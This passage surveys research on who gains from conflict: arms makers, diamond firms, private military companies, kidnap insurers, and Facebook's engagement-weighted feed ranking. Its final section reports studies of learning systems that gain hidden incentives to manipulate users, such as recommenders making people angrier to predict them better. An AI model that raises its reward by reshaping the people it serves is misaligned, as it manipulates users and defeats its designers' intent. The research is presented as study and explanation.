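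There is much less evidence that such attempts worked. The Bath Iron Works story reached readers, but nobody showed that it changed a vote on the naval bill. The best evidence of an effect on demand is that Boeing's agent believed the sale to Canton helped him in Nanking, but he was a salesman describing his own success. To show an effect on war itself, the senators or the royal commissioners would have needed to compare similar disputes with and without an arms agent at work, and neither group attempted this. Statistical studies of who gains from war, and what they do about it, came only several decades later.

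## 1995 to 2019: economists measure who gains from war

In the 1990s several civil wars dragged on although neither side seemed close to winning. In Angola the rebel movement UNITA sold diamonds, the government sold oil, and both spent the money on weapons. In *The Economic Functions of Violence in Civil Wars* (1998), the political scientist David Keen argued that making money had become a goal of such wars, not just a way to fund them. Armed groups and the people who traded with them could live off looting, protection fees and smuggling for as long as the fighting lasted, so continuing the war was sometimes more attractive than winning it.

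The economist Paul Collier, working with Anke Hoeffler, used statistics to look for economic causes of war. They reported that countries whose natural resource exports were large relative to their economies had a higher risk of civil war. Other researchers could not find the same link. James Fearon and David Laitin thought the link came from how Collier and Hoeffler had grouped years into five-year periods and dropped cases with missing data. Even an undisputed link would have revealed little about who gained from war, since a country's export figures don't show which people or companies earned more because of it.

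### The bias ratio

A war can be bad for a country and good for the person who decides on it. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, worked out when such a person would choose to fight. In their model, two countries know each other's strength and can go to war or not. A war costs each country a fraction c of its wealth, win or lose, and the winner also takes a fraction g of the loser's wealth. The decision-maker, who could be a monarch, a general or the median voter, holds a share a of the country's wealth and would receive a share a′ of anything the country won. Jackson and Morelli call the ratio of these shares political bias:

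B = a′ / a

With B equal to one, the leader's gains and losses are in the same proportion as the country's. B is above one for a general who keeps much of the plunder, or for a president whose chances of re-election improve in wartime. It is below one for a leader who would lose office after a defeat. If p is the chance of winning, W the country's own wealth and V the other country's, the leader prefers war when

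B × p × g × V > [c + (1 − p) × g] × W

The left side is the expected spoils, multiplied by the bias, and the right side is the expected loss.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country expects to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the 10 plus half of 40), so on average it ends up 10 poorer. A leader with bias B still prefers war if 20B is more than 30, so if B is above 1.5. Suppose the leader holds a tenth of the country's wealth and would get a fifth of the spoils, a bias of 2. The leader expects to gain 4 and lose 3, while the rest of the country expects a net loss of 11.

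In this model, a country may be willing to pay a biased leader for peace if it can trust the leader to keep the bargain, so bias does not always cause a war. In the example, an unbiased neighbour would pay up to 10 to avoid fighting, and the leader with a bias of 2 would accept 5. A leader with a bias above 3 would want more than 10, so the two countries would fight. They would also fight if both leaders had a bias of 3, because no payment would satisfy both. Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that suits both. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may be why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

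Citizens may therefore want a leader with a stake in conflict. A country whose leader has a bias of 3 can collect the full 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting. Jackson and Morelli show that when payments are possible, at least one of the two countries will choose a biased leader. This choice can lead to war if nobody knows in advance how large the spoils will be. If the winner would take 60 instead of 40, the leader with a bias of 3 wants nearly 17 to stay at peace, but the neighbour will still pay no more than 10, so they fight.

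This leader can start the war, while the arms makers that the Nye Committee investigated could only try to sway a government. In the return formula, the leader has both the stake and the influence. But Jackson and Morelli did not measure any real leader's bias, which would be hard because much of what a leader gains from war is power or fame. A company's gains are easier to observe if its shares are traded.

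### Reading a stake from share prices

Investors try to guess what a war is worth to a company, and the share price moves with their guesses. An event study uses those movements. Because shares also rise and fall with the market as a whole, the researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally follow the market and then subtracts that part:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

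Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier data. If a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, it should rise 0.6% on a day when the market rises 0.5%. If it falls 3.4% instead, its abnormal return is −4 percentage points. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or reach investors late.

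The event has to be a surprise, because the share price already reflects a ceasefire that everyone expects. If the event is a surprise, the abnormal return gives a rough measure of the company's stake in conflict, but it isn't evidence of what the company has done.

Companies in the Basque Country did better in peace. The separatist group ETA declared a truce in September 1998. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) found evidence that shares of companies with much of their business in the region did relatively well as the truce became credible and relatively badly when it ended. They also estimated that terrorism had left the region's output per person about 10 percentage points below that of a comparison region built from statistics.

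### Diamond companies and the death of Jonas Savimbi

Jonas Savimbi, the leader of UNITA, had returned to war after refusing to accept his defeat in Angola's 1992 election. A 1994 peace agreement broke down four years later. The war ended more suddenly than most, and with a clearer winner. Savimbi died in an ambush on 22 February 2002, and the two sides signed a ceasefire six weeks later.

Guidolin and La Ferrara (2007), in *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not*, used Jonas Savimbi's death to study what peace was worth to the companies that mined Angola's diamonds. They compared seven companies that had operations in Angola and shares on major stock exchanges with similar diamond companies that had no Angolan concessions. Angola's oil came from offshore platforms, away from the fighting, but its diamond mines were in the middle of it, so the mining companies ought to have welcomed peace more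 than most.

Shares in the Angolan group fell, with an abnormal return of −4 percentage points on the day, while the comparison group showed no effect. Duarte, summarising the study for Harvard, gives the cumulative fall over three days as 7%.

Seven companies make a small sample, and a one-day fall in share prices can have many causes. But Duarte also reports that shares fell further for companies with more of their assets in Angola, and that other events marking the end of the war lowered share prices too. Unrelated bad news would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

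Guidolin and La Ferrara suggest several reasons why investors preferred the war, and EconoSpeak's *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* (2008) quotes their explanation at length. The fighting kept new competitors away. The government and UNITA both needed cash immediately and undercut each other on the price of mining rights. One former miner recalled foreign dealers paying UNITA only $250 for the right to prospect. The companies may also have made profitable unofficial deals that a more transparent peacetime government would have stopped.

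Unofficial deals explain the evidence least well, because news of anti-corruption measures during the war raised the companies' share prices, according to Duarte. The war also did not fully protect the companies from the government, which suspended their contracts with the state diamond company and seized the largest prospecting concessions in early 2000, while the fighting continued. Investors may have expected worse treatment once the government no longer had a rival.

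UNITA charged a low price partly because United Nations sanctions had made trade with the rebels illegal, so it had to offer very favourable terms to anyone still willing to buy. The sanctions presumably drove away some buyers, but they raised the profits of those who stayed.

Angola offers strong evidence that companies gained from a war but weak evidence that they prolonged it. UNITA paid for weapons with diamonds, and between 1992 and 1997 it supplied an estimated 8 to 10% of the world's rough diamonds by value. Its customers therefore helped to keep it fighting, whether or not they cared how the war went, but the seven companies in the study were not necessarily among them. A company would have lost value on the day Savimbi died whether it had lobbied against peace or only mined where it had a licence, so the losses do not show that the companies prolonged the war.

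War can also move prices in markets far from the fighting. Guidolin and La Ferrara's *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* reports that 73% of the conflicts that broke out in one region important for oil had a measurable effect on the price of oil futures (contracts to buy or sell oil later at a set price). Prices fell after 46% of the conflicts and rose after 27%. An investor who traded systematically on the outbreak of conflicts would have earned abnormal returns. Such an investor has a stake in war without owning a mine or a factory, but usually has no means of starting a war.

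### Arms makers under embargo

Investors may know that a company is breaking the law to profit from a war, even though the company will not report it. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu studied multinationals that had lost property to foreign governments and stood to gain if US-backed coups removed those governments. Shares in the most exposed companies rose after officials in Washington authorised a coup, even though the authorisations were top secret. For a fully nationalised company, the abnormal return was 9% over four days and more than 13% over sixteen. The authorisations accounted for more of the rise than the coups themselves.

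DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, used the same kind of investor knowledge to look for smuggling. They picked eighteen surprising events that worsened or eased the fighting in eight countries while those countries were under United Nations arms embargoes, including Angola, Sierra Leone and the former Yugoslavia. When the fighting worsens, an arms maker that obeys the embargo should lose value because legal sales will take longer to resume, while one that is secretly selling should gain value because it will get more orders.

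The sample was 153 weapons companies. DellaVigna and La Ferrara split them by how corrupt their home countries were, on the theory that a company in a corrupt country runs less risk of punishment. The average abnormal returns over three days, in percentage points, were:

| Company's home country | Fighting worsened | Fighting eased |
|---|---|---|
| Less corrupt | −0.54 | +0.32 |
| More corrupt | +1.06 | −0.49 |

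Share prices of companies in more corrupt countries moved in the direction expected if the companies were smuggling in 13 of the 18 events. If rises and falls were equally likely, 13 or more matches would occur about 5% of the time. DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the calculation for 396 other dates in the 200 trading days before and after the events, and only one produced as large a gap between the two groups. The gap disappeared for events outside an embargo, when companies in both groups could sell legally. It would probably have remained if companies in corrupt countries just happened to make the right weapons for civil wars.

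DellaVigna and La Ferrara chose the events partly by counting news stories and partly by reading the history of each war, which leaves some room for doubt. With a wider set of 35 events, the effects were about half as large. The researchers also warn that the results are averages and do not prove that any particular company broke an embargo. Some companies may have sold to middlemen who then broke it. They estimate from share prices that illegal trade was worth $1 million to $3 million a year to a typical company.

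The embargoes did work on some companies. Arms makers in less corrupt countries lost value when the fighting got worse, so they had come to gain from peace. If everyone obeyed an embargo, the whole industry would lose from the war. In practice, law-abiding companies left the market to smugglers, who then faced less competition and had more reason to want the war to continue. A ban lowers the total profit from a war but can raise the profit of those most willing to ignore it, as had happened with UNITA's diamonds.

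### Private military companies

Private military companies sell combat, training, guarding and supplies to governments and sometimes to rebels. A company paid a monthly fee loses that income when the war ends. Unlike a mining company, it can prolong the war just by fighting cautiously. Its client may never find out, because the company's managers know far more about the work and can blame slow progress on the enemy.

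Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2013), in *Private Military Companies, Opportunities, and Termination of Civil Wars in Africa*, examined African civil wars between 1990 and 2008 that had killed at least 1,000 people in battle. They assumed that all private military companies wanted profit and asked when profit would lead them to end a war. They found that companies working for a government were more likely to help end the fighting when they faced more competition. A government with several contractors can compare them and dismiss one that is stalling, while a lone contractor has more opportunity to underperform and keep its contract.

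They also argue that the form of payment matters. Some governments paid military companies with the right to mine diamonds or other resources. A mine usually yields more in peacetime, so a company paid this way should want a quick victory. The fall in diamond shares after Savimbi's death seems to contradict this, but the companies may have started from different positions. A military company whose concession lies in rebel territory earns nothing until the rebels leave. The mining companies in Angola already had their concessions, on terms set while the government was weak, and peace put those terms at risk.

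Executive Outcomes, a company that fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s, partly fits the argument. Ko's *Private Military Organizations, Resource Concessions, and Conflict Termination* describes how the company gained control of Sierra Leone's diamond market through a related mining firm, and how in Angola it inflicted the defeats that led UNITA to negotiate in 1994. But the peace in Angola did not last, and Ko points out that a war recorded as over may start again soon afterwards.

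Ko's own statistics, from his master's thesis, suggest the opposite, since wars in which a private military company held a resource concession were less likely to end in any given year. The result was not statistically significant, as chance would produce one like it about 9% of the time. Another thesis, *Private military companies in Africa*, found no relationship between the presence of such companies and the length of a war. That does not necessarily conflict with Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski. If lone contractors lengthen wars and competing ones shorten them, a study that records only whether any company was present could find no effect on average.

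In all these studies, it is hard to tell whether private armies caused wars to be longer or shorter. Governments hire them when they are losing or when their own soldiers are unreliable, and those conditions may themselves affect how long a war lasts. A war that ends within six months is also over before most contractors could arrive, so a simple comparison of averages would make contractors look as if they prolonged wars. Ko avoided part of this problem by estimating, for each year that a war was still going on, how likely it was to end.

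A long war gives more companies time to arrive, which would link competition with longer wars, so timing alone probably does not explain why competition was linked with shorter ones. Money might explain it, because a government that can afford several contractors can also afford more ammunition and better pay for its own troops, and it might have won sooner without private help. Africa had too few large civil wars in those eighteen years to separate these possibilities with confidence. In *Private Militaries and the Security Industry in Civil Wars*, Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2020) later extended the work to smaller wars and to records of fraud and human rights violations by contractors in Iraq, where a client's ability to watch its contractors matters just as much.

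### Kidnap insurers

Kidnap insurers would have no customers if kidnapping stopped, yet they work to keep ransoms low. *Kidnap: Inside the Ransom Business* (2019), by the economist Anja Shortland, describes how they do it.

A kidnap insurer stands to lose from conflict while its policies run, because customers pay a fixed premium in advance and the insurer reimburses the ransom if someone covered by a policy is kidnapped. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies at £2,000 each, taking in £2 million. Five kidnappings with ransoms of £200,000 each would cost it £1 million, and a sixth would cost another £200,000 without bringing in any more premiums. If the insurer's advisers could bargain every ransom down by a quarter, it would save £250,000 on the first five.

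Suppose the same firm instead took a 10% commission on each ransom for arranging the payment. It would have the same customers and depend on kidnapping just as much, but it would earn £20,000 from each case, and more whenever the kidnappers held out for a higher ransom.

Over a longer period the insurer's interests are mixed. A wave of kidnappings frightens people into buying policies and lets insurers charge more at renewal. But an insurer that let ransoms rise to gain from this would pay the higher ransoms straight away and share the new customers with its competitors. When one insurer keeps ransoms low, its competitors also benefit because kidnapping becomes less attractive to criminals, so each insurer is tempted to leave the hard bargaining to the others. According to Shortland, they don't because the trade is small and concentrated in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, where firms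 can hold each other to common rules.

The policy also helps because it only reimburses the ransom. The family or employer has to find the money first, so the kidnappers are more likely to believe them when they say they cannot pay more. However, slow bargaining keeps hostages in captivity longer. Shortland learned much of this from people who work in the trade and have reason to describe it favourably. The contract itself is better evidence, because anyone can work out from its terms who pays for the next kidnapping.

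### When dependence went with longer conflict

How much a business depended on conflict was a poor guide to whether it prolonged one. It mattered more whether another month of fighting, or another kidnapping, added to the business's income or its costs. Kidnap insurers, for example, depend entirely on conflict but lose money on each case.

Wars tended to last longer when private military companies had no competitors, probably because the companies were paid for as long as the war continued and their clients could neither judge their work nor replace them. Wars tended to end sooner when a government could choose among several contractors. It is unclear whether paying contractors in mining rights shortens or prolongs wars. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski expect it to shorten them, but Ko's weak result suggests it prolongs them.

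Nobody measured whether the actions of the diamond companies and arms makers affected how long the wars lasted. Share prices show that some of these companies gained from fighting, and that some of the arms makers probably sold weapons illegally. Whether those sales made a war longer would depend on how easily the buyers could have found the same weapons elsewhere, which share prices don't measure.

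## 2009 to 2021: social media feeds ranked by engagement

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 as a page of updates from a user's friends. In 2009 it added the "like" button, and Twitter added a retweet button, which shares someone else's post with one's own followers. Both companies could now count these responses to each post, which they called engagement. The term also covers clicks, replies and time spent. Facebook ranked posts because users had far more of them than they could read. Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, wrote in *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) that if the ranking is poor, "people don't engage".

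Someone at a social media company has to decide how much a comment or an angry reaction counts in ranking the feed. This makes the company's stake in users' arguments easier to find than a mining company's stake in a war, which economists had to infer from its share price.

### From predicted reactions to a ranking

Facebook (2021) published the basic formula on its engineering blog. Software predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

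V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

V is the post's score for one user at one moment. Y₁ is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight for that response. The system has more than 1,000 posts to rank each day for an average user. A quick model picks about 500 of them, a larger model scores those one by one, and a final step applies rules such as not showing several videos in a row.

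People choose the weights, unlike the probabilities, which come from data. In early 2018 Facebook adopted a point scale to measure how well the feed was working, Metz reported from internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, as did a reshare with no added text. A comment of roughly five or more different words earned 30.

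Suppose a feed uses these points as its weights and has two posts for a user called Ana. One friend has posted a photo from a charity run, and another has reshared a post calling the supporters of a rival party traitors.

| Ana's response | Weight | Charity run: chance | Points | Attack: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 8% | 0.08 |
| "Love" (run) or "angry" (attack) | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.50 |
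| Long comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Score | | | 0.80 | | 2.08 |

The attack goes to the top of Ana's feed, even though a hundred users like her would respond to the run 35 times and to the attack only 23 times. Most of the attack's score comes from comments, and a comment earns 30 points whether it is a joke, a condolence or an insult. Even if an angry reaction earned no points, the attack would score 1.58 and still rank first. The order would change only if a comment also earned fewer than 10.5 points.

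Facebook's scale favoured interactions between people who knew each other. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If Ana argued only with strangers, the attack would score 0.62, less than the charity run. But people also argue with their friends and relatives, and the points for those arguments counted in full.

The feed in this example benefits when Ana and her friends argue, because its score rises. It affects a quarrel only by choosing what people see, like an agent that forwards an insult and holds back an apology.

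### Meaningful social interactions

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and the company's data scientists never fully worked out why. In January 2018 Facebook announced that the News Feed would prioritize "posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, *Bringing People Closer Together*, 2018). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to friends, and that he expected users to spend less time on the site. A few weeks later he also gave a commercial reason, saying that time people spent interacting was "more profitable" than time they spent watching or reading, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018).

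Much of what is known about the change comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook and disclosed tens of thousands of internal documents in 2021. According to Metz, staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments, in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much more people would then post. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, thought this research quite limited. Facebook did not seem to have asked people about the content of the posts or comments.

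In tests that August, the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). An internal note from November 2019 also credited MSI with raising revenue. These gains came from the whole change, including more conversation between friends, so they do not show how much Facebook earned from hostility.

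### Warnings from staff and complaints from parties

In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes. One employee asked whether this would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to a screenshot described by Nieman Lab (2021). In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's researchers found something similar. In a November 2018 memo called "Does Facebook reward outrage?", one of them showed that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the problem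 extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties in several European countries also complained, a Facebook team reported in April 2019. One Polish party's social media staff estimated that the share of their posts that were negative had risen from half before the change to 80% after it, and they blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried not to use them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

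Outside data support only part of what the parties said, and they may find it convenient to blame Facebook for their own attacks. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a *Washington Post* report, described an analysis by Dominik Batorski, whose firm Sotrender studies social media. After 2018, negative posts by the main Polish parties were more likely to get many shares. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

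The disputants here were political parties, which had their own reasons to attack each other. There is fairly good evidence that Facebook came to reward their attacks. It is less clear that the parties attacked more as a result, since the strongest evidence is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour.

### Changing the weights

Facebook lowered the weight of all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with false or abusive political content or false health claims. That July, staff proposed counting some reactions as no more than a like, or as nothing, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do this worldwide. In 2020 it cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it cut "angry" to zero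 and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Before settling on zero for "angry", staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After the change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is some of the best evidence in the Haugen documents that the weights affected what people saw. It is also evidence that Facebook had gained little or nothing from the extra weight on anger.

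The angry emoji was a small part of the system. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. They had an effect because they were concentrated on certain posts.

Facebook found it harder to stop rewarding posts for reshares. A post's score depended partly on how likely people further down a chain of reshares were to share or comment on it. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this part of the score for political and health posts, after doing so reduced false content in tests. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed a wider change. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff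 with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

Facebook also lowered the scores of posts that its software classified as harmful, which worked like a penalty in the return formula. The penalty was sometimes far too small. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that some scored as much as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

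### The company's stake and the software's

Facebook wanted more conversation and measured it by comments and reactions, so it built a ranking system that scored higher when people quarrelled. As far as the documents show, nobody designed the system to cause conflict. Jeff Horwitz, who led the *Journal*'s reporting, said that Facebook "did not really think that much about externalities" (harms to others) and found out late what its products had done, according to Harvard Gazette's *Reporter details dark inner workings of Facebook* (2021).

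Facebook's financial interest differed from what its ranking formula measured. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suggest that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, since it earned its money from advertisers who did not want their ads next to such content. His argument has some merit. Some employees compared outrage to fast food, which sells well until customers worry about their health. Advertisers' displeasure or users' regret would eventually lower Facebook's income, but it would not lower a post's score in the meantime unless someone included it in the formula.

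Another Facebook test weakens Zuckerberg's argument. Engagement fell when the company showed people fewer of the posts that users had rated "bad for the world", and it did not approve the feature as tested, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021). Facebook probably benefited from divisive posts in general, at least in the short run, but probably not from the extra weight it gave angry emojis.

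Under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the hostility was a side effect, because Facebook wanted comments and friendly ones would have served it just as well. But by 2019 its researchers had explained the side effect to managers, who kept much of the system in place. The managers were then in a similar position to Henry Carse of Electric Boat, who sold submarines even though he expected they might help bring on a war.

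### Which posts people share

Rathje and colleagues examined 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's political side or to the other side, such as "liberal", "Republican" or a politician's name. They then estimated how the number of shares varied with these counts, adjusting for the account's number of followers and whether the post had a link or picture.

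Each additional word about the other side was associated with about 67% more shares (41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress). Words about the author's own side had no significant association with shares on average, and each negative word, such as "bad", was associated with only about 14% more. Posts about the other side also drew many more comments, laughing emojis and angry reactions, responses that Facebook had chosen to reward.

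The study counted mentions of opponents and did not directly measure out-group hostility, meaning content that attacks or demeans a group its author does not belong to. One of the most popular posts in the sample, from a liberal news outlet, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. Many popular posts about opponents were attacks, and the angry reactions suggest that attacks were common, but readers can also react angrily to plain news about the other side.

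The study is also correlational, as Rathje and colleagues acknowledge, although the word "drives" in their title suggests causation. People may share posts about opponents because they enjoy them, and would do so even in a feed sorted by time. The ranking may show those posts to more people, who then have more chances to share them. Or big political events may lead politicians to write more about their opponents and readers to share more of everything. All three would link words about the other side with shares, but the ranking would be responsible only in the second case. Separating them requires changing the ranking for randomly chosen users and not for others, as researchers did in experiments published from 2023 on.

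### How feedback teaches outrage

A feed can also change what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked at whether Twitter users express more outrage after others reward them for it. They trained software on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then used the software to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger whom security staff had dragged off a plane.

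When the likes and shares per outraged tweet doubled, a user expressed about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect can build up over time and across millions of users, and that it may be larger for politicians, whose feedback can much more than double. The effect was weaker in users who had been on Twitter longer, possibly because they had already learned what their followers liked.

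These results are also correlational. People who are often outraged may choose to follow extreme accounts, and a shocking week can produce both more outrage and more likes. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants saw a simulated Twitter feed and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They were told to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and the odds of choosing one rose by about 10% with each round. Participants whose feed was full of outrage mostly started with outraged tweets and had less to learn from the likes.

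In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those. Whether rewards make users angrier therefore depends on what the platform rewards. The experiments show that feedback can change what people choose to post, though the participants' only goal was to get likes. On a real platform, other users give the likes, but the ranking determines how many people see a post and can like it. Brady and colleagues concluded that a company could amplify outrage this way even if its designers did not intend to.

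*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers overestimated how outraged people felt when they wrote posts, and that this led readers to overestimate how hostile political groups were to each other. A feed could therefore make a conflict look worse to the people in it without changing anyone's opinion of the other side.

### Myanmar

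In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not determine how far the posts had led to violence and asked for an independent investigation.

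Facebook commissioned its own assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, which reported in November 2018 that people had used the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this and said it had hired more reviewers who could read Burmese. Both inquiries dealt largely with posts that Facebook had failed to remove. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the company's ranking had also actively spread hatred of the Rohingya and that it owed them reparations. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, replied that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and that feedback from local groups and the UN mission guided its safety work in Myanmar, but it did not address the claim about ranking.

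The change to "meaningful social interactions" came five months after the violence of August 2017, so it cannot have contributed to it. Facebook already ranked posts by engagement before the change, and that earlier ranking could have contributed. But Myanmar's military also ran propaganda pages under false identities, and those pages would have reached their followers without any ranking. The reports give strong evidence that people used Facebook to incite hatred, but much weaker evidence of how many more people saw the incitement because of the ranking, which only the company had the data to measure.

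Poor moderation left more hateful posts in the pool that Facebook's algorithm ranked. In a disclosure to the US financial regulator, quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Haugen said that Facebook removed as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech.

### Ethiopia and the Kenyan courts

Facebook tried changing the ranking in countries where it feared violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook document, describes a plan for a month-long test in most of the countries staff considered most at risk, apart from the United States. One version of the feed would slow down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares. Another would show fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. The third would not use the prediction of how widely people would share a post further down the chain. Each version would go to 1% of users, with another 1% as a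 comparison group.

None of these changes required anyone to decide whether a post was hateful, which helped in countries whose languages Facebook's software handled badly. One employee wrote that showing fewer repeatedly reshared posts had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. If so, the normal ranking had been spreading more of it than necessary. The document does not report whether violence also fell.

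War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. A year later, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after people posted threats against him on Facebook. His son, Abrham Meareg, is suing Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts during the war, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). They want an apology, changes to the ranking algorithm and a restitution fund for victims. The fund would be about $2.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

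Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that was not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025 and asked the Chief Justice to appoint a panel of judges to hear the case. Meta asked for permission to appeal (Amnesty International, *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict*, 2025). No court appears to have publicly ruled since then on whether the allegations are true. In February 2026 a Kenyan court postponed its rulings in two other cases that former content moderators had brought against Meta over their working conditions and dismissal (Capital News, *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*, 2026).

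If the case goes to trial, the plaintiffs could ask for ranking records that the UN mission never had. Those records might show how many people saw the threats against Meareg Amare, and how many saw them because Facebook's software had moved the posts up the feed. A judge could find that Facebook should have removed the posts even without knowing how many people saw them because of the ranking. But the demand to change the algorithm depends on that number, because a new ranking would do little about threats that had spread mainly through people's own followers and private messages.

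## 2019 to 2025: how a learning system acquires an incentive to influence others

Facebook's ranking software gave high scores to posts that started arguments, but it treated the user as fixed when scoring each post. A learning system can also raise its own score by changing people, for example by making them angrier and so easier to predict. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers worked out when training gives a system an incentive to do this and how to remove that incentive. They tested their ideas on systems far simpler than today's language model agents, but later work still uses their definitions and theorems.

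### Making users easier to predict

Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how often it correctly predicts what a user will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the second route. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. One of the paper's examples is a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates. Its recommender may then score higher only because the outlet's users are easier to predict.

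Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training, and hidden otherwise. Training a recommender only on the next click doesn't reward it for how today's article changes tomorrow's audience, so its incentive to change the audience stays hidden. They asked how easily a change in the training method could reveal that incentive.

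The researchers used a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ point per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The agents were trained on the current round's reward alone, so they should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

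The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent, scores them regularly, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to keep cooperating scored higher and multiplied. In large populations the agents often ended up cooperating, although each copy still learned only from the current round. Cooperation is harmless here, but the same process would select for any behaviour that reduces an agent's reward slightly now and changes the future in its favour.

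A simple learning algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action also kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, so selection among copies was not the only cause of cooperation. The algorithm usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. As a result, it overestimated the benefit of cooperating.

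In a simulated news service, population-based training made 20 recommenders accurate sooner, but the recommenders also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained normally. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so it is evidence about training methods and not about real readers.

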